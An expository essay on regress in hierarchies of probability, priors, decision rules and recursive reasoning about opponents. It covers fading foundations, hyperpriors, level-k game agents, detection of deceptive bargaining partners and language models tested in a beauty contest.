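In 1739 David Hume argued that a series like this would destroy every belief. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, illustrates the argument with someone who must solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If they have solved 95% of such equations correctly, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. This first step is sensible, but Hume then claims that reason obliges us to doubt the 95% as well, then to doubt our estimate of that doubt, and so on. Each doubt removes a little confidence, and he thought that no finite amount could survive endless reductions.

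In *Fading Foundations* (2017), Atkinson and Peijnenburg collect later versions of the worry. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, rejected second-order probabilities in 1954 because once they are allowed, "the introduction of an endless hierarchy seems inescapable", and he could not see how to interpret such a hierarchy. Nicholas Rescher argued that if all we have is a probability of 0.9 that the probability is 0.9, and so on without end, we know effectively nothing.

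### The missing term

Hume's argument seems to multiply confidence by some factor for every doubt. If that factor is 0.9, confidence falls to about 0.12 after twenty doubts and keeps falling toward zero. C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell made the same calculation in the twentieth century. The calculation leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though its support is false.

Let A₀ be the claim and A₁ its support. Write α for the probability of A₀ if A₁ is true and β for its probability if A₁ is false. Then

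P(A₀) = αP(A₁) + β(1 − P(A₁)) = β + (α − β)P(A₁)

Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing β term in a 1949 letter to Russell, who conceded within weeks. Lewis held out, doubting that the corrected series could converge to anything except zero.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that it can. Take α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, so that P(A₀) = 0.2 + 0.7P(A₁). If A₁ depends on A₂ in the same way, substituting gives

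P(A₀) = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.49P(A₂)

After k substitutions, the top level has weight 0.7ᵏ, and the sum of the other terms approaches β/(1 − α + β), which is ⅔ here.

| Levels | Weight of the top level | P(A₀) if the top is false | P(A₀) if the top is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.6661 | 0.6669 |

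Thirteen levels determine the answer to within 0.01, regardless of what is true at the top level. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this form of convergence in depth "fading foundations".

The speed depends on α − β. In one of their examples, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. The limit is again ⅔, but a distant ancestor's influence shrinks only as 0.97ᵏ, so it takes 152 generations to fall below 1%.

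The learner can't work out α and β from any of this. A mistake about them matters much more if it repeats at every level than if it occurs once, high in the hierarchy. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 at the tenth link alone changes the answer by about 0.001, while raising it at every link changes the limit from 0.67 to 0.75. If the learner knows only that α is between 0.85 and 0.95 and β is between 0.15 and 0.25, the limit could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.83, and adding levels doesn't narrow that range.

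### When the top level keeps its influence

If α and β differ from level to level, the weight of the top level is the product of all the differences α − β below it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that this product fails to vanish only when 1 − α and β both approach zero sufficiently fast on the way up, roughly faster than 1/n at level n. (The exact requirement is that all these gaps add up to a finite total.)

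In their example, the difference at level n is 1 − 1/(n + 2)². As levels are added, the product of these differences approaches ½, and P(A₀) approaches ⅜ plus half the probability of the top level. P(A₀) could therefore be anything from 0.375 to 0.875. An infinite hierarchy has no top level, so it doesn't determine P(A₀). In the extreme case, each statement is true exactly when the next one is. Then α = 1 and β = 0 at every level, and P(A₀) equals the probability of the top level in any finite chain.

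Surprisingly, then, an error at the top of the hierarchy affects the learner more when the links between levels are nearly perfect, because less precise links weaken the error as it passes down.

### Reasons, and probabilities of probabilities

The bacteria form a chain of reasons, in which each Aₙ is a separate fact about the world. In a hierarchy of probabilities, A₁ is the statement that A₀ has a probability of 0.9, A₂ is the statement that A₁ has a probability of 0.9, and so on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg distinguish the two structures but prove that they obey the same equations, provided each order has its own probability function. With a single function, the learner would be asserting that the probability is 0.9 while also doubting it.

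They describe a physical version to show that the hierarchy makes sense. One machine makes coins that land heads 90% of the time, another makes coins that land heads 20% of the time, and an assistant mixes a pile from both. If 90% of the pile comes from the first machine, a random coin from it lands heads with probability 0.83. The assistant could then mix a second pile with 83% of its coins from the first machine, which lowers the probability of heads to 0.781, and use that number to set the share in a third. The probability of heads approaches ⅔ as the assistant adds more piles in this way.

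Rescher's example therefore has an answer once we specify β. If β = 0.3, successive corrections give 0.84, 0.804 and 0.782, approaching 0.75. The equations are the same as for the bacteria, but β is much harder to find in a hierarchy of probabilities. A biologist can count bacteria whose mothers lacked the trait, but it is far less clear what to count to find the probability of rain given that "the probability of rain is 0.9" is false.

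### Does reason demand another level?

Millican's more basic objection to Hume is that nothing obliges us to take the next step. Checking our record on quadratic equations is worthwhile because the record contains information. Checking how well we judge our own reliability would need a different record comparing our past estimates of our reliability with our actual reliability, and few people keep one. Even with such a record, we would probably change what we would pay for insurance but not our solution to the equation.

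Thomas Reid had already objected that a further review need not lower confidence. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748. Millican suspects that he dropped it after trying it on concrete cases. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

Millican's test suits software well because it turns a question about rationality into one about data. An extra level makes no difference to a single bet, but it controls how the learner revises its beliefs as evidence comes in. A learner that is certain a coin is fair and a learner that considers every bias equally likely both give heads a probability of ½ on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the first learner still gives ½, while the second gives 11/12.

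### What data reveal about each level

Bayesian statisticians routinely build these hierarchies. A hyperparameter is a parameter of a prior distribution, and a hyperprior is a prior over hyperparameters. Suppose a slot machine's payouts vary around its average θ₁, the averages of machines in a casino vary around the casino's average θ₂, and the averages of casinos vary around a city-wide average θ₃. Each of these three distributions has a variance of 1, and the learner's prior for θ₃ has a variance of 10.

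One payout gives the learner 1.28 nats of information about the machine, 0.94 about the casino and 0.73 about the city. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Goel and DeGroot proved in 1981 that this ordering holds in general. In *Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions*, Roberts and Rosenthal (2001) describe the result as showing that the influence between the top and bottom of a hierarchy never grows as levels are added.

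The reason is the data-processing inequality, which states that information cannot increase as it passes through intermediate steps. Write I(θ; y) for the information that a payout y gives about θ. We can split the information about θ₁ and θ₂ together in two ways:

I(θ₁; y) + I(θ₂; y given θ₁) = I(θ₂; y) + I(θ₁; y given θ₂)

The casino affects the payout only through the machine, so once we know θ₁, we learn nothing more about θ₂ from the payout. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(θ₁; y) is at least as large as I(θ₂; y). The same argument applies at each higher level.

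If a top level of variance 10 is k unit-variance steps above a single observation, the observation provides ½ ln(1 + 10/k) nats of information about that level. The learner's standard deviation for the top level is 3.16 before the observation.

| Steps k | Information (nats) | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.24 |
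| 100 | 0.05 | 3.02 |

As with α and β, near-perfect links are the exception. If the steps have variances of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the total variance never exceeds 2, and the information never falls below 0.90 nats, however many steps there are.

More data from one machine can teach the learner only a limited amount about the casino. In a two-level model with a prior variance of 10 for the casino's average, one payout gives 0.90 nats of information about that average. Playing the same machine forever raises this to only 1.20 nats, because even complete knowledge of one machine is a single sample of the casino's machines. Testing ten machines thoroughly gives 2.31 nats.

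### Infinitely many priors

A designer who can't defend any particular hyperprior might keep adding levels. Roberts and Rosenthal study what happens as the number of levels goes to infinity. Suppose that the topmost parameter is 0 and that each level adds a normally distributed step with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With ten levels, the bottom parameter's probability density at 0 is 3.5 times its density at 5. With a thousand levels, the two densities differ by about 1%. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that the prior becomes flat in the limit for any step distribution with a mean of zero, a finite variance and a bounded density.

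For positive quantities, where each level multiplies the value by a random factor, the limiting density is proportional to 1/x if the logarithms of the factors average zero. The range from 1 to 2 then gets the same weight as the range from 100 to 200. Both limits match the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for statisticians who want to assume as little as possible. Neither limit depends on the choice at the top of the hierarchy, so the effect of that choice fades as levels are added.

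A bias shared by every level also persists here. If each normal step has mean m and variance v, the limiting density at x is e^(m(x − y)/v) times that at y. With m = 0.1 and v = 1, a value ten units higher has 2.7 times the density, although each level's bias is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

These limits are also improper, meaning that their total weight is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1. Statisticians often accept this because the data usually produce a proper distribution. It causes more trouble for an agent that has to act before it has any data. Under a flat prior, the expected payout of an untried slot machine is undefined, so the agent can't compare it with the machine next to it.

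### A prior over tasks

A reinforcement learner that moves between related tasks needs a prior over tasks, whether a designer writes it down or earlier training produces it. The casino example shows which mistakes in that prior the learner can recover from.

Let each task be a new machine that pays the same unknown amount θ every round, so that one play reveals everything. The agent can also decline to play, for a payoff of 0. It believes that machines in this casino have a mean payout of μ and a variance of 1. If the task lasts T rounds, trying the machine once and then choosing the better option is worth

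μ + (T − 1) × E[max(θ, 0)]

where E is the agent's expectation. Trying is worthwhile if this is positive.

| Believed casino average μ | Shortest task in which the agent tries the machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 rounds |
| −1 | 14 |
| −2 | 237 |
| −3 | about 7,850 |

Suppose the true average is 0, each task lasts 100 rounds, and the agent is certain that μ = −2. It never plays, although half of the machines would have paid, and so gives up about 40 per task on average. A thousand more tasks don't help, because it collects no payouts that could show its mistake. An overly optimistic agent does collect payouts, so it can correct itself after a few disappointing machines if it allows for doubt about μ.

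Allowing for doubt about μ requires one more level. If the agent keeps its pessimistic estimate of −2 but gives μ a variance of 3, the shortest task in which it tries the machine falls from 237 rounds to 14. Adding another unit-variance level above that lowers it only to 10. (These figures count only the gain within one task. An agent that plans across tasks has even more reason to try, since one machine's payout is evidence about the next.)

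But wide hyperpriors can also reduce an agent's payoff. An agent with the same estimate and a total standard deviation of 20 tries a machine in any task longer than one round. If machines in this casino do average −2 with a variance of 1, the agent loses nearly 2 per task in short tasks, at least until it has learned what the casino is like.

An agent can correct its errors about a slot machine by playing it, about a casino by playing many of its machines, and about how casinos differ by playing in many casinos. Similarly, an agent trained in only one simulator has a sample of one at the level of simulators, however long it trains there. It may learn the simulator's tasks perfectly and still have almost no evidence about how much a real environment might differ. If its prior gives the real environment zero probability, its model is misspecified, and no amount of updating within that model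 will help.

This suggests, as a rough rule, that a level is worth learning if the agent will see several draws from it. The level above the highest learned one still matters because it can determine whether the agent explores at all, but a fixed and fairly wide prior is often enough there.

### Uncertainty about the decision rule

An agent can have the right probabilities and still be unsure how to act on them. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, but some people think a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. If the agent is unsure which rule is right, it needs a second-order rule for combining them, and it may be unsure about that rule too.

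An agent chooses between a sure payoff of 30 and a gamble that pays 100 or 0 with equal probability. It assigns 50% probability to each of two decision rules, expected value and a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst case. The gamble scores 50 under expected value and 25 under the cautious rule, so only expected value favours it over the sure 30. Applying both rules again, with these two scores as equally likely outcomes, gives 37.5 and 31.25, so both rules now favour the gamble. The next round gives about 34.4 and 32.8. Each round divides the gap between the scores by four, and they converge to 33⅓.

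Two levels are enough to determine that the uncertain option beats a sure payoff of 30. If the sure payoff were exactly 33⅓, the rules would disagree at every finite level, even though the two options tie in the limit.

Scores settle like this if the agent considers finitely many rules and these conditions hold:

- every rule gives a score in every situation, on one shared numerical scale;
- small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the scores;
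- the same rules, with the same probabilities, apply at every level;
- the overall score always lies strictly between the highest and lowest candidates, if they differ.

The last condition makes the range of scores shrink at every level. Continuity prevents the range from levelling off at a positive width, because applying the rules once more at that width would leave the range unchanged, and compromise requires it to shrink. A more general proof drops the conditions about small changes and identical levels, but it continues the hierarchy past every finite level, which is of no use to a computer.

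Some familiar rules prevent the scores from settling on a compromise. Maximin, for example, scores an option by its worst case. Suppose an agent gives maximin a probability of 1% at every level and expected value the other 99%. A gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.99, and otherwise nothing, scores 99 under expected value at the first level, 98.01 at the second and less than 1 after 459 levels. This is Hume's regress again, and it has the same cause as before. Maximin's score stays at 0, which amounts to setting β = 0 with α = 0.99. If the agent also gives some weight to a rule that scores options by their best case, the range of scores never narrows.

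An agent could limit the damage by allowing only compromising rules at some levels, as long as such levels keep recurring, but it would need a reason to exclude other rules from those levels. The use of a shared scale is also open to dispute. If the agent rescales the scores separately at each level, two options can swap scores forever.

The approach is also somewhat circular, because an agent that doubts the conditions needs a rule for handling that doubt. Some philosophers conclude that at least one rule must apply to an agent whatever it believes about rules, but they disagree about whether that rule belongs at the first level or higher up. In practice, whoever writes the software settles the matter, because a program that weighs several decision rules still runs on code that specifies how to weigh them.

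## What have experiments found about each extra level?

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent does well to reason exactly one level deeper than its opponent. Suppose the base-level model always plays rock. A level-1 agent then plays paper, a level-2 agent plays scissors, and a level-3 agent plays rock again. Each level beats the one below it, but the level-3 agent loses to the level-1 agent because paper beats rock. An experiment can therefore show only how much an extra level helps against particular opponents, starting from a particular base-level model.

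### Games against hand-built agents

*How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated four repeated competitive games, including variants of rock-paper-scissors. The simplest agents, called zero-order, predict an opponent's next move from its past moves and attribute no beliefs to it. A first-order agent also considers that its opponent may be a zero-order agent trying to predict it, a second-order agent considers that its opponent may be a first-order agent, and so on. First- and second-order agents clearly beat shallower opponents, but third-order reasoning added little.

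These agents avoid the level-3 player's problem described above. A deeper agent makes a prediction at every order up to its own and gives more weight to the orders whose predictions have been accurate, so it can act like a shallower agent when that works better.

The pattern was different in negotiation. In *Negotiating with Other Minds* (2017), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had agents trade the coloured chips they needed to reach a goal on a board, without knowing each other's goals. First-order reasoning helped only a little, but second-order reasoning helped a lot because a second-order agent could work out what its own offers would reveal about its goal. So the second level of reasoning can add more than the first.

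Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Programs that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop private codes that don't work with other partners. Cui and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, started from a partner that acts at random and trained each level to respond to the one below. A random partner has no code, so the first level can rely only on what the hints literally state. Training all the levels at the same time produced agents that played well with partners they hadn't trained with, including a bot built to imitate people. The hierarchy seems to help mainly because its base level gives separately trained agents a common starting point.

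### Levels inside a learning algorithm

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) builds the levels into neural networks that learn by trial and error. Before each move, a level-k agent simulates k rounds of responses, starting from random play. One version responds to the level just below, and another responds to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5.

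Wen and colleagues tested the first version on the beauty contest, with the target set at either 0.7 or 1.1 times the average guess. The table shows the guesses that agents settled on when playing against copies of themselves, alongside those of a standard learner that ignores the other players' reasoning.

| Game | Standard learner | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
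| 0.7, two players | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.7, ten players | 30.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1.1, ten players | 52.2 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 99.0 | 100 |

The first level appears to produce nearly all of the improvement, but the algorithms differ in other ways, so we can't credit the whole drop from 30.2 to 0.3 to one level of reasoning. In the ten-player game with a target of 0.7, an earlier one-level method from the same research group settled on 9.8, while a method with no levels settled on 8.7. Levels 1, 2 and 3 can be compared more fairly, and the gains between them are small except in the third game.

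The agents' guesses also ended up much closer to the equilibrium than their depth would suggest. If base-level players guess randomly with an average of 50 and the target is 0.7 times the average, one level of reasoning gives a guess of 35 and three levels give about 17. The level-1 agents reached 0.3 because each round of training built on the earlier rounds. A shallow agent that keeps learning can therefore reach the answer that a very deep agent would calculate at once, at least in a game where repeated responses lead to the equilibrium.

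In another test, two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt a stag and 2 if both choose the safe option. Hunting the stag alone earns 1. Agents with at least one level reached the better outcome, while agents with none often ended up at the worse one. I wouldn't count this result as evidence that depth helps, because Wen and colleagues' method assumes that the other player tends to do what is good for the agent, and in the stag hunt that assumption leads directly to the better outcome.

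Wen and colleagues state that higher-level strategies in their framework are never worse than lower-level ones. This can't hold against arbitrary opponents, because in rock-paper-scissors a higher-level strategy can lose to an opponent that a lower-level one would beat. When Wen and colleagues' agents played the beauty contest against six other learning methods, the version that responds to a mixture of lower levels did best. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that this mixture is fixed during training, so the agent never revises it to suit the opponent it meets.

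### What it costs to be one level short

An agent can lose heavily to an opponent one level deeper, even if it updates its beliefs without error. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated this with interactive POMDP agents in a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

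The receiver believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One makes random offers. The other two are hagglers, which open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses. One haggler insists on keeping at least 0.1, and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does well against these types. It identifies the sender within a few rounds, refuses a haggler's offers until they stop improving, and accepts whatever a random sender offers, since refusing wouldn't affect later offers.

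A deeper sender can predict all of this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a haggler would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver continues to accept them. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's threshold.

More data don't help the receiver. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so twelve low offers in a row are as likely as any other sequence of twelve. The random sender remains the best of the receiver's three hypotheses, and because Bayes' rule only compares them with one another, the receiver can't use it to detect that all three might be wrong.

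Extra depth would solve the problem, but a better list of simple types might too. If the receiver's list had included a fourth type that opens high and then drops, the receiver could have recognised the trick without attributing any beliefs to the sender. This fits Schipper and Zhou's earlier result that the right base-level model lets one level of thinking account for any rationalizable action. However, the designer would have to think of the trick first, and a sender that reasons more deeply could switch to another one.

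### Noticing without understanding

Alon and colleagues give the receiver a way to discover that its list is wrong. After each round, it runs two checks on every type:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compares them with the real sequence. To do this, it compresses each sequence with gzip, a standard file-compression program. A real sequence that compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones is suspicious. Constant offers of 0.1, for instance, compress too well to look random.
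2. It simulates what it would have earned from that type by now and checks whether its actual earnings fall within the expected range.

The receiver permanently removes any type that fails either check from its list. Once the list is empty, the receiver abandons its model and switches to a fallback policy. In the bargaining game, the fallback is to refuse every further offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the fallback is the strategy with the best worst-case result.

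The second check forces the sender to pay more to pass as random. If the receiver accepts everything, a truly random sender pays it 6 units over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Suppose the receiver rules out the random type when its total is in the lowest tenth of what it would expect from that type. To stay hidden to the end, the sender then has to pay roughly 4.6 units, or 0.38 a round, compared with 1.2 units if it offered 0.1 every round.

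The receiver still doesn't know what the sender is doing or why. Its fallback deters the deeper sender because that sender can simulate the receiver, including the alarm, and predict that getting caught would end its income. In the simulations, the sender that insists on keeping at least half avoided the game unless the checks were loose, while the less demanding sender made larger and more varied offers. A sender that couldn't predict the alarm would trigger it, and both players would lose.

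The main drawback of these checks is false alarms. As described, the earnings check rejects totals that are too high as well as too low. If it cuts off a tenth at each end, a random sender has about a one in five chance of failing in any given round, and no type can return after failing. Alon and colleagues note that the receiver could ignore totals that are too high. They tried five settings for each check, with 50 simulations of every combination. Under strict settings, the receiver often mistook random senders for impostors and earned less than it would have without checks.

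Strict settings could also hurt the receiver when it faced the less demanding deeper sender. That sender kept up its disguise for as long as this was profitable, then stopped and triggered the alarm. Under some settings, the receiver earned less than half of what it would have earned with no checks. Looser settings let the sender satisfy both tests while still paying less than a random sender would.

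Alon and colleagues assume that only a difference in depth can make the receiver's model fail. Outside a simulation, a wrong base-level model or wrong assumed payoffs could equally trigger the alarm, and permanent refusal is a poor response to a modelling error. An agent that can tolerate some losses could instead explore and build a new model of the opponent. One method from 2021 learns from experience how to respond to deeper opponents, but Alon and colleagues object that it cannot detect when an opponent is deeper and the agent needs to retrain.

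### Language models in a guessing game

Nobody sets a truncation depth in a language model, so researchers have to infer its depth from its answers. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ToM4AI 2026*, did this with a repeated beauty contest. Players pick a number from 0 to 200, and the target is half the average. Random guesses average 100, so a level-1 player picks 50, a level-2 player picks 25, and the equilibrium is 0. The players were four models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

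When four copies of the same model played each other, the two smaller models guessed within a narrow range and never approached 0, even when prompted to reason step by step. The two larger models started lower and reduced their guesses from round to round, as people do.

In a second experiment, models of all four sizes played each other and predicted the average before guessing. Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that the larger models tracked the average more accurately, but the predictions they report don't support this very well.

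| Round | True average | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The 3-billion-parameter model has the smallest average error, at 14.3, compared with 19.3 for the largest model and 22.3 for the second largest. In the last two rounds, the smallest model's prediction exactly matches the previous round's average, so it was probably copying that number. From round 2 onwards, always repeating the last average would have given an error of 21.7, slightly below the largest model's 22.6. These figures seem to come from a single game, so the differences between models may be mostly noise.

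In the first round, three of the models predicted an average of 100 and one predicted 150. Their best guesses given those predictions were about 50 and 75, which would have produced an average of 56. The actual average was 106, so at least some of the models failed to act on their own predictions, and prompting them for deeper predictions wouldn't fix that.

Guesses in later rounds are an even worse measure of depth. A player that halves the previous average every time needs only one level of reasoning, yet its guesses still fall towards 0. In this game, the average never fell by as much as half from one round to the next. Natarajkumar and colleagues also warn that the smaller models' better play in the mixed group may reflect following the prompt's instructions rather than a real ability to model other players. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and these are small models, so we can learn little from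 the results about the strongest systems of 2026.

### Depth or recall?

Other tests use direct questions about beliefs, based on stories in which one character thinks that another thinks something. The early results conflict. *HI-TOM* (He et al., 2023) found that language models became less accurate as the order of belief rose. *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks* (Street et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order questions.

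Neither result establishes how deeply a model reasons, because many such stories closely resemble published ones. In a classic example, a character sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. In 2023, Ullman tested a language model on a version with a transparent bag, where she should expect popcorn, and the model still answered as if she would trust the label. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) cites this finding in a review of the field and reports that most authors doubt that language models have a genuine theory of mind. Much of that literature is about older models, though, and a newer model might pass these variations.

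Order is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Cuzzolin describes a proposal to rate a task by the number of distinct states a solver must track. By that standard, a first-order question about a busy scene could be harder than a fourth-order question about two people and a box.

The beauty contest also has a recall problem. A model may guess 0 through unlimited reasoning or because it has read that 0 is the equilibrium. A better test would use unfamiliar payoffs, tell the model how its opponents choose, and change only their depth. In the half-average game with a large enough group, a model that reasons about its opponents should pick 25 against random players and 12.5 against level-1 players, while one that remembers the equilibrium would pick 0 against both.

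### One level above the opponent

If an opponent reasons at a fixed depth, an agent can try to infer that depth and respond from one level above. It only needs to distinguish between levels that lead to different moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the base-level model plays rock, level-1 and level-4 opponents both play paper, so scissors beats either of them.

This approach fails when both players use it, because they can't both be one level above each other. It is also risky when there is little evidence. A mixture over levels is safer because the agent doesn't have to commit to one level, but the form of the mixture matters.

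*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* weights an opponent's possible levels by a Poisson distribution and updates its mean after each round. Suppose a level-4 agent meets an opponent that always plays at level 3. The estimated mean approaches 3, but a Poisson distribution with that mean is so spread out that, even after excluding the levels a level-4 agent doesn't consider, level 3 gets a probability of only 35%, however long they play. That spread makes sense for an agent that meets a new member of a population each round. Against a single opponent, I would keep a separate probability for each level, so that the probability of the correct level can approach 1.

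The framework also avoids solving a POMDP by calculating the value of each action against each level separately and picking the action with the best average. This amounts to assuming that the opponent's level will be revealed after the next move, whatever the agent does. The calculation therefore gives no extra value to a move for helping the agent find out how deeply the opponent reasons.

### Weighing cost against benefit

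*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) summarises a 2016 model by Alaoui and Penta in which a player keeps adding levels of reasoning until the effort of the next one outweighs its expected gain. The model separates what a player is able to work out from what it believes about its opponent, so a capable player may still choose a shallow strategy against someone it considers shallow.

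For example, suppose that in the two-firm supply game demand is 1, the rival supplies the equilibrium amount of ⅓, and a base-level firm supplies nothing. The table shows how much profit a firm loses at each level, compared with the best it could do.

| Level | Supply | Profit lost | Gain from the latest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1111 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0278 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0069 | 0.0208 |
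| 3 | 0.375 | 0.0017 | 0.0052 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |

If each level costs 0.002, the firm should stop at level 3. If the first level costs 0.0005 and each further level costs ten times as much as the one before, it should stop at level 2. Costs would grow this way for an interactive POMDP agent with ten models per level.

Stopping at the first unprofitable level works well here because each level gains a quarter as much as the one before. It works badly in the email game, where a truncated general that has handled ten messages attacks at any cutoff from one to ten, so the second to tenth orders appear worthless. The eleventh makes it stay home, which avoids a loss of 2 if the other general is also staying home. In the negotiation experiments, an agent that stopped because first-order reasoning gained little would have missed the large benefit of the second order. Deciding whether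 to stop from the next level alone therefore makes sense only when there is some reason to expect gains to keep shrinking.

Evans and Prokopenko replace the sharp stop with gradually increasing noise, in what they call the Quantal Hierarchy model. A player's sensitivity to payoffs is β at the top level and

βₖ = βγᵏ

at k levels down, where γ is between 0 and 1. When βₖ is close to zero, the player treats all actions at that level as equally good, and deeper reasoning has no effect. Suppose β = 10 and one action is worth 1 more than another. At the top level, the better action is about 22,000 times as likely. With γ = 0.5, it is only 1% more likely ten levels down, while with γ = 0.9 this takes 66 levels. The two parameters therefore determine the depth, and nobody has to set it separately.

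They compared this model with four others on 24 data sets from experiments with people. For each set, they fitted the models to part of the data, predicted the rest, and ranked the models from 1 (best) to 5.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Quantal Hierarchy | 1.37 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 1.75 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 3.20 |
| Level-k | 4.12 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4.55 |

The second-placed model, quantal response equilibrium, has no cutoff. Its players make mistakes, but everyone correctly anticipates how often the others do. It beat both models that have a cutoff but no noise, and it predicted beauty contest guesses better than the Quantal Hierarchy did in five of six groups. Noise seems to explain more of people's behaviour in these games than limited depth does.

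Limited depth mattered more in the centipede game, where two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. In the six-move version, the Quantal Hierarchy had an error of 0.35, compared with 1.12 for the quantal response equilibrium. This makes sense because a player in a long game has to anticipate several later decisions, and the model allows each decision to be less predictable than the one before.

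Evans and Prokopenko fitted β and γ to people's choices in each game, which tests how well their model predicts those choices. They didn't test whether an artificial agent with those values would earn more than one with a different depth, so a designer can't use these results to choose where to truncate.

### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether another level is worth the computation creates its own regress. The agent has to estimate what the level would gain, which also takes computation, so it should ask whether the estimate is worth making, and so on. Lipman raised this objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). As Evans and Prokopenko describe it, the agent can either act now or compute. If it computes, it faces the same choice again with the new result, possibly without end. Lipman investigated whether this sequence reaches a fixed point.

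His answer, roughly, is that it can. We can describe an agent with limited reasoning as choosing optimally from its own point of view if the description includes its uncertainty about what its own computations would reveal. Asking how to choose then leads back to a choice that the description already covers. Harsanyi's types close the hierarchy of beliefs about other players in a similar way. Like a type space, his answer shows that the idea is consistent but doesn't give the agent a way to find the fixed point.

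A software agent can avoid part of the regress by not choosing a depth in advance. It can compute its level-1 response, then its level-2 response, and so on until it has to move. If each level takes ten times as much computation as the one before, computing every level up to the last takes only about 11% more work than computing the last one alone. The agent still has to choose which response to use, and in rock-paper-scissors the deepest one may lose.

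## What do convergence theorems require of agents that model each other?

An agent can assign probabilities to the ways its opponents might play and update them as it observes play, without choosing how deeply to reason. Several theorems show that, in the long run, each agent learns to predict the others and their play ends up close to an equilibrium. These theorems don't require agents to represent beliefs about beliefs, but they do require each agent's prior to cover what its opponents actually do, which is hard to arrange when the opponents are learning too.

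### When forecasts merge with the truth

These theorems rest on merging of opinions, a result about a single forecaster that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. The forecaster sees an endless series of observations from some process and updates by Bayes' rule. If the forecaster's prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, the forecasts converge with probability one to the true probabilities, both for the next observation and for events in the distant future. This condition on the prior is called absolute continuity.

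A grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the true process positive probability, is the simplest way to satisfy this requirement. If the prior gives the true process 1%, then an event with a true probability of 0.5 has a prior probability of at least 0.005. The weight on the true process is also unlikely to fall far as data arrive. The chance that it ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%, and the chance that it ever falls below a hundredth is at most 1%. Rival hypotheses that keep making worse predictions lose weight.

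Absolute continuity is stricter than it looks because it also covers events that no finite number of observations can verify. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the forecaster considers every bias equally likely. The long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 60% with probability one, but the prior assigns this event probability zero because a single point in a continuous range has no weight. Absolute continuity therefore fails, even though the forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.6. This weaker kind of learning is often enough for an agent that discounts the future.

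### From good forecasts to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied merging to players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and maximises its expected discounted payoff given a prior over the others' strategies. A strategy here is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. An opponent that learns, or that reasons a hundred levels deep, still follows some such rule. The argument has four steps:

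1. The players' actual strategies determine the true probability of every course the game could take. Each player's own strategy and prior determine the probabilities that this player expects. Assume that each player's expectations satisfy absolute continuity with respect to the truth.
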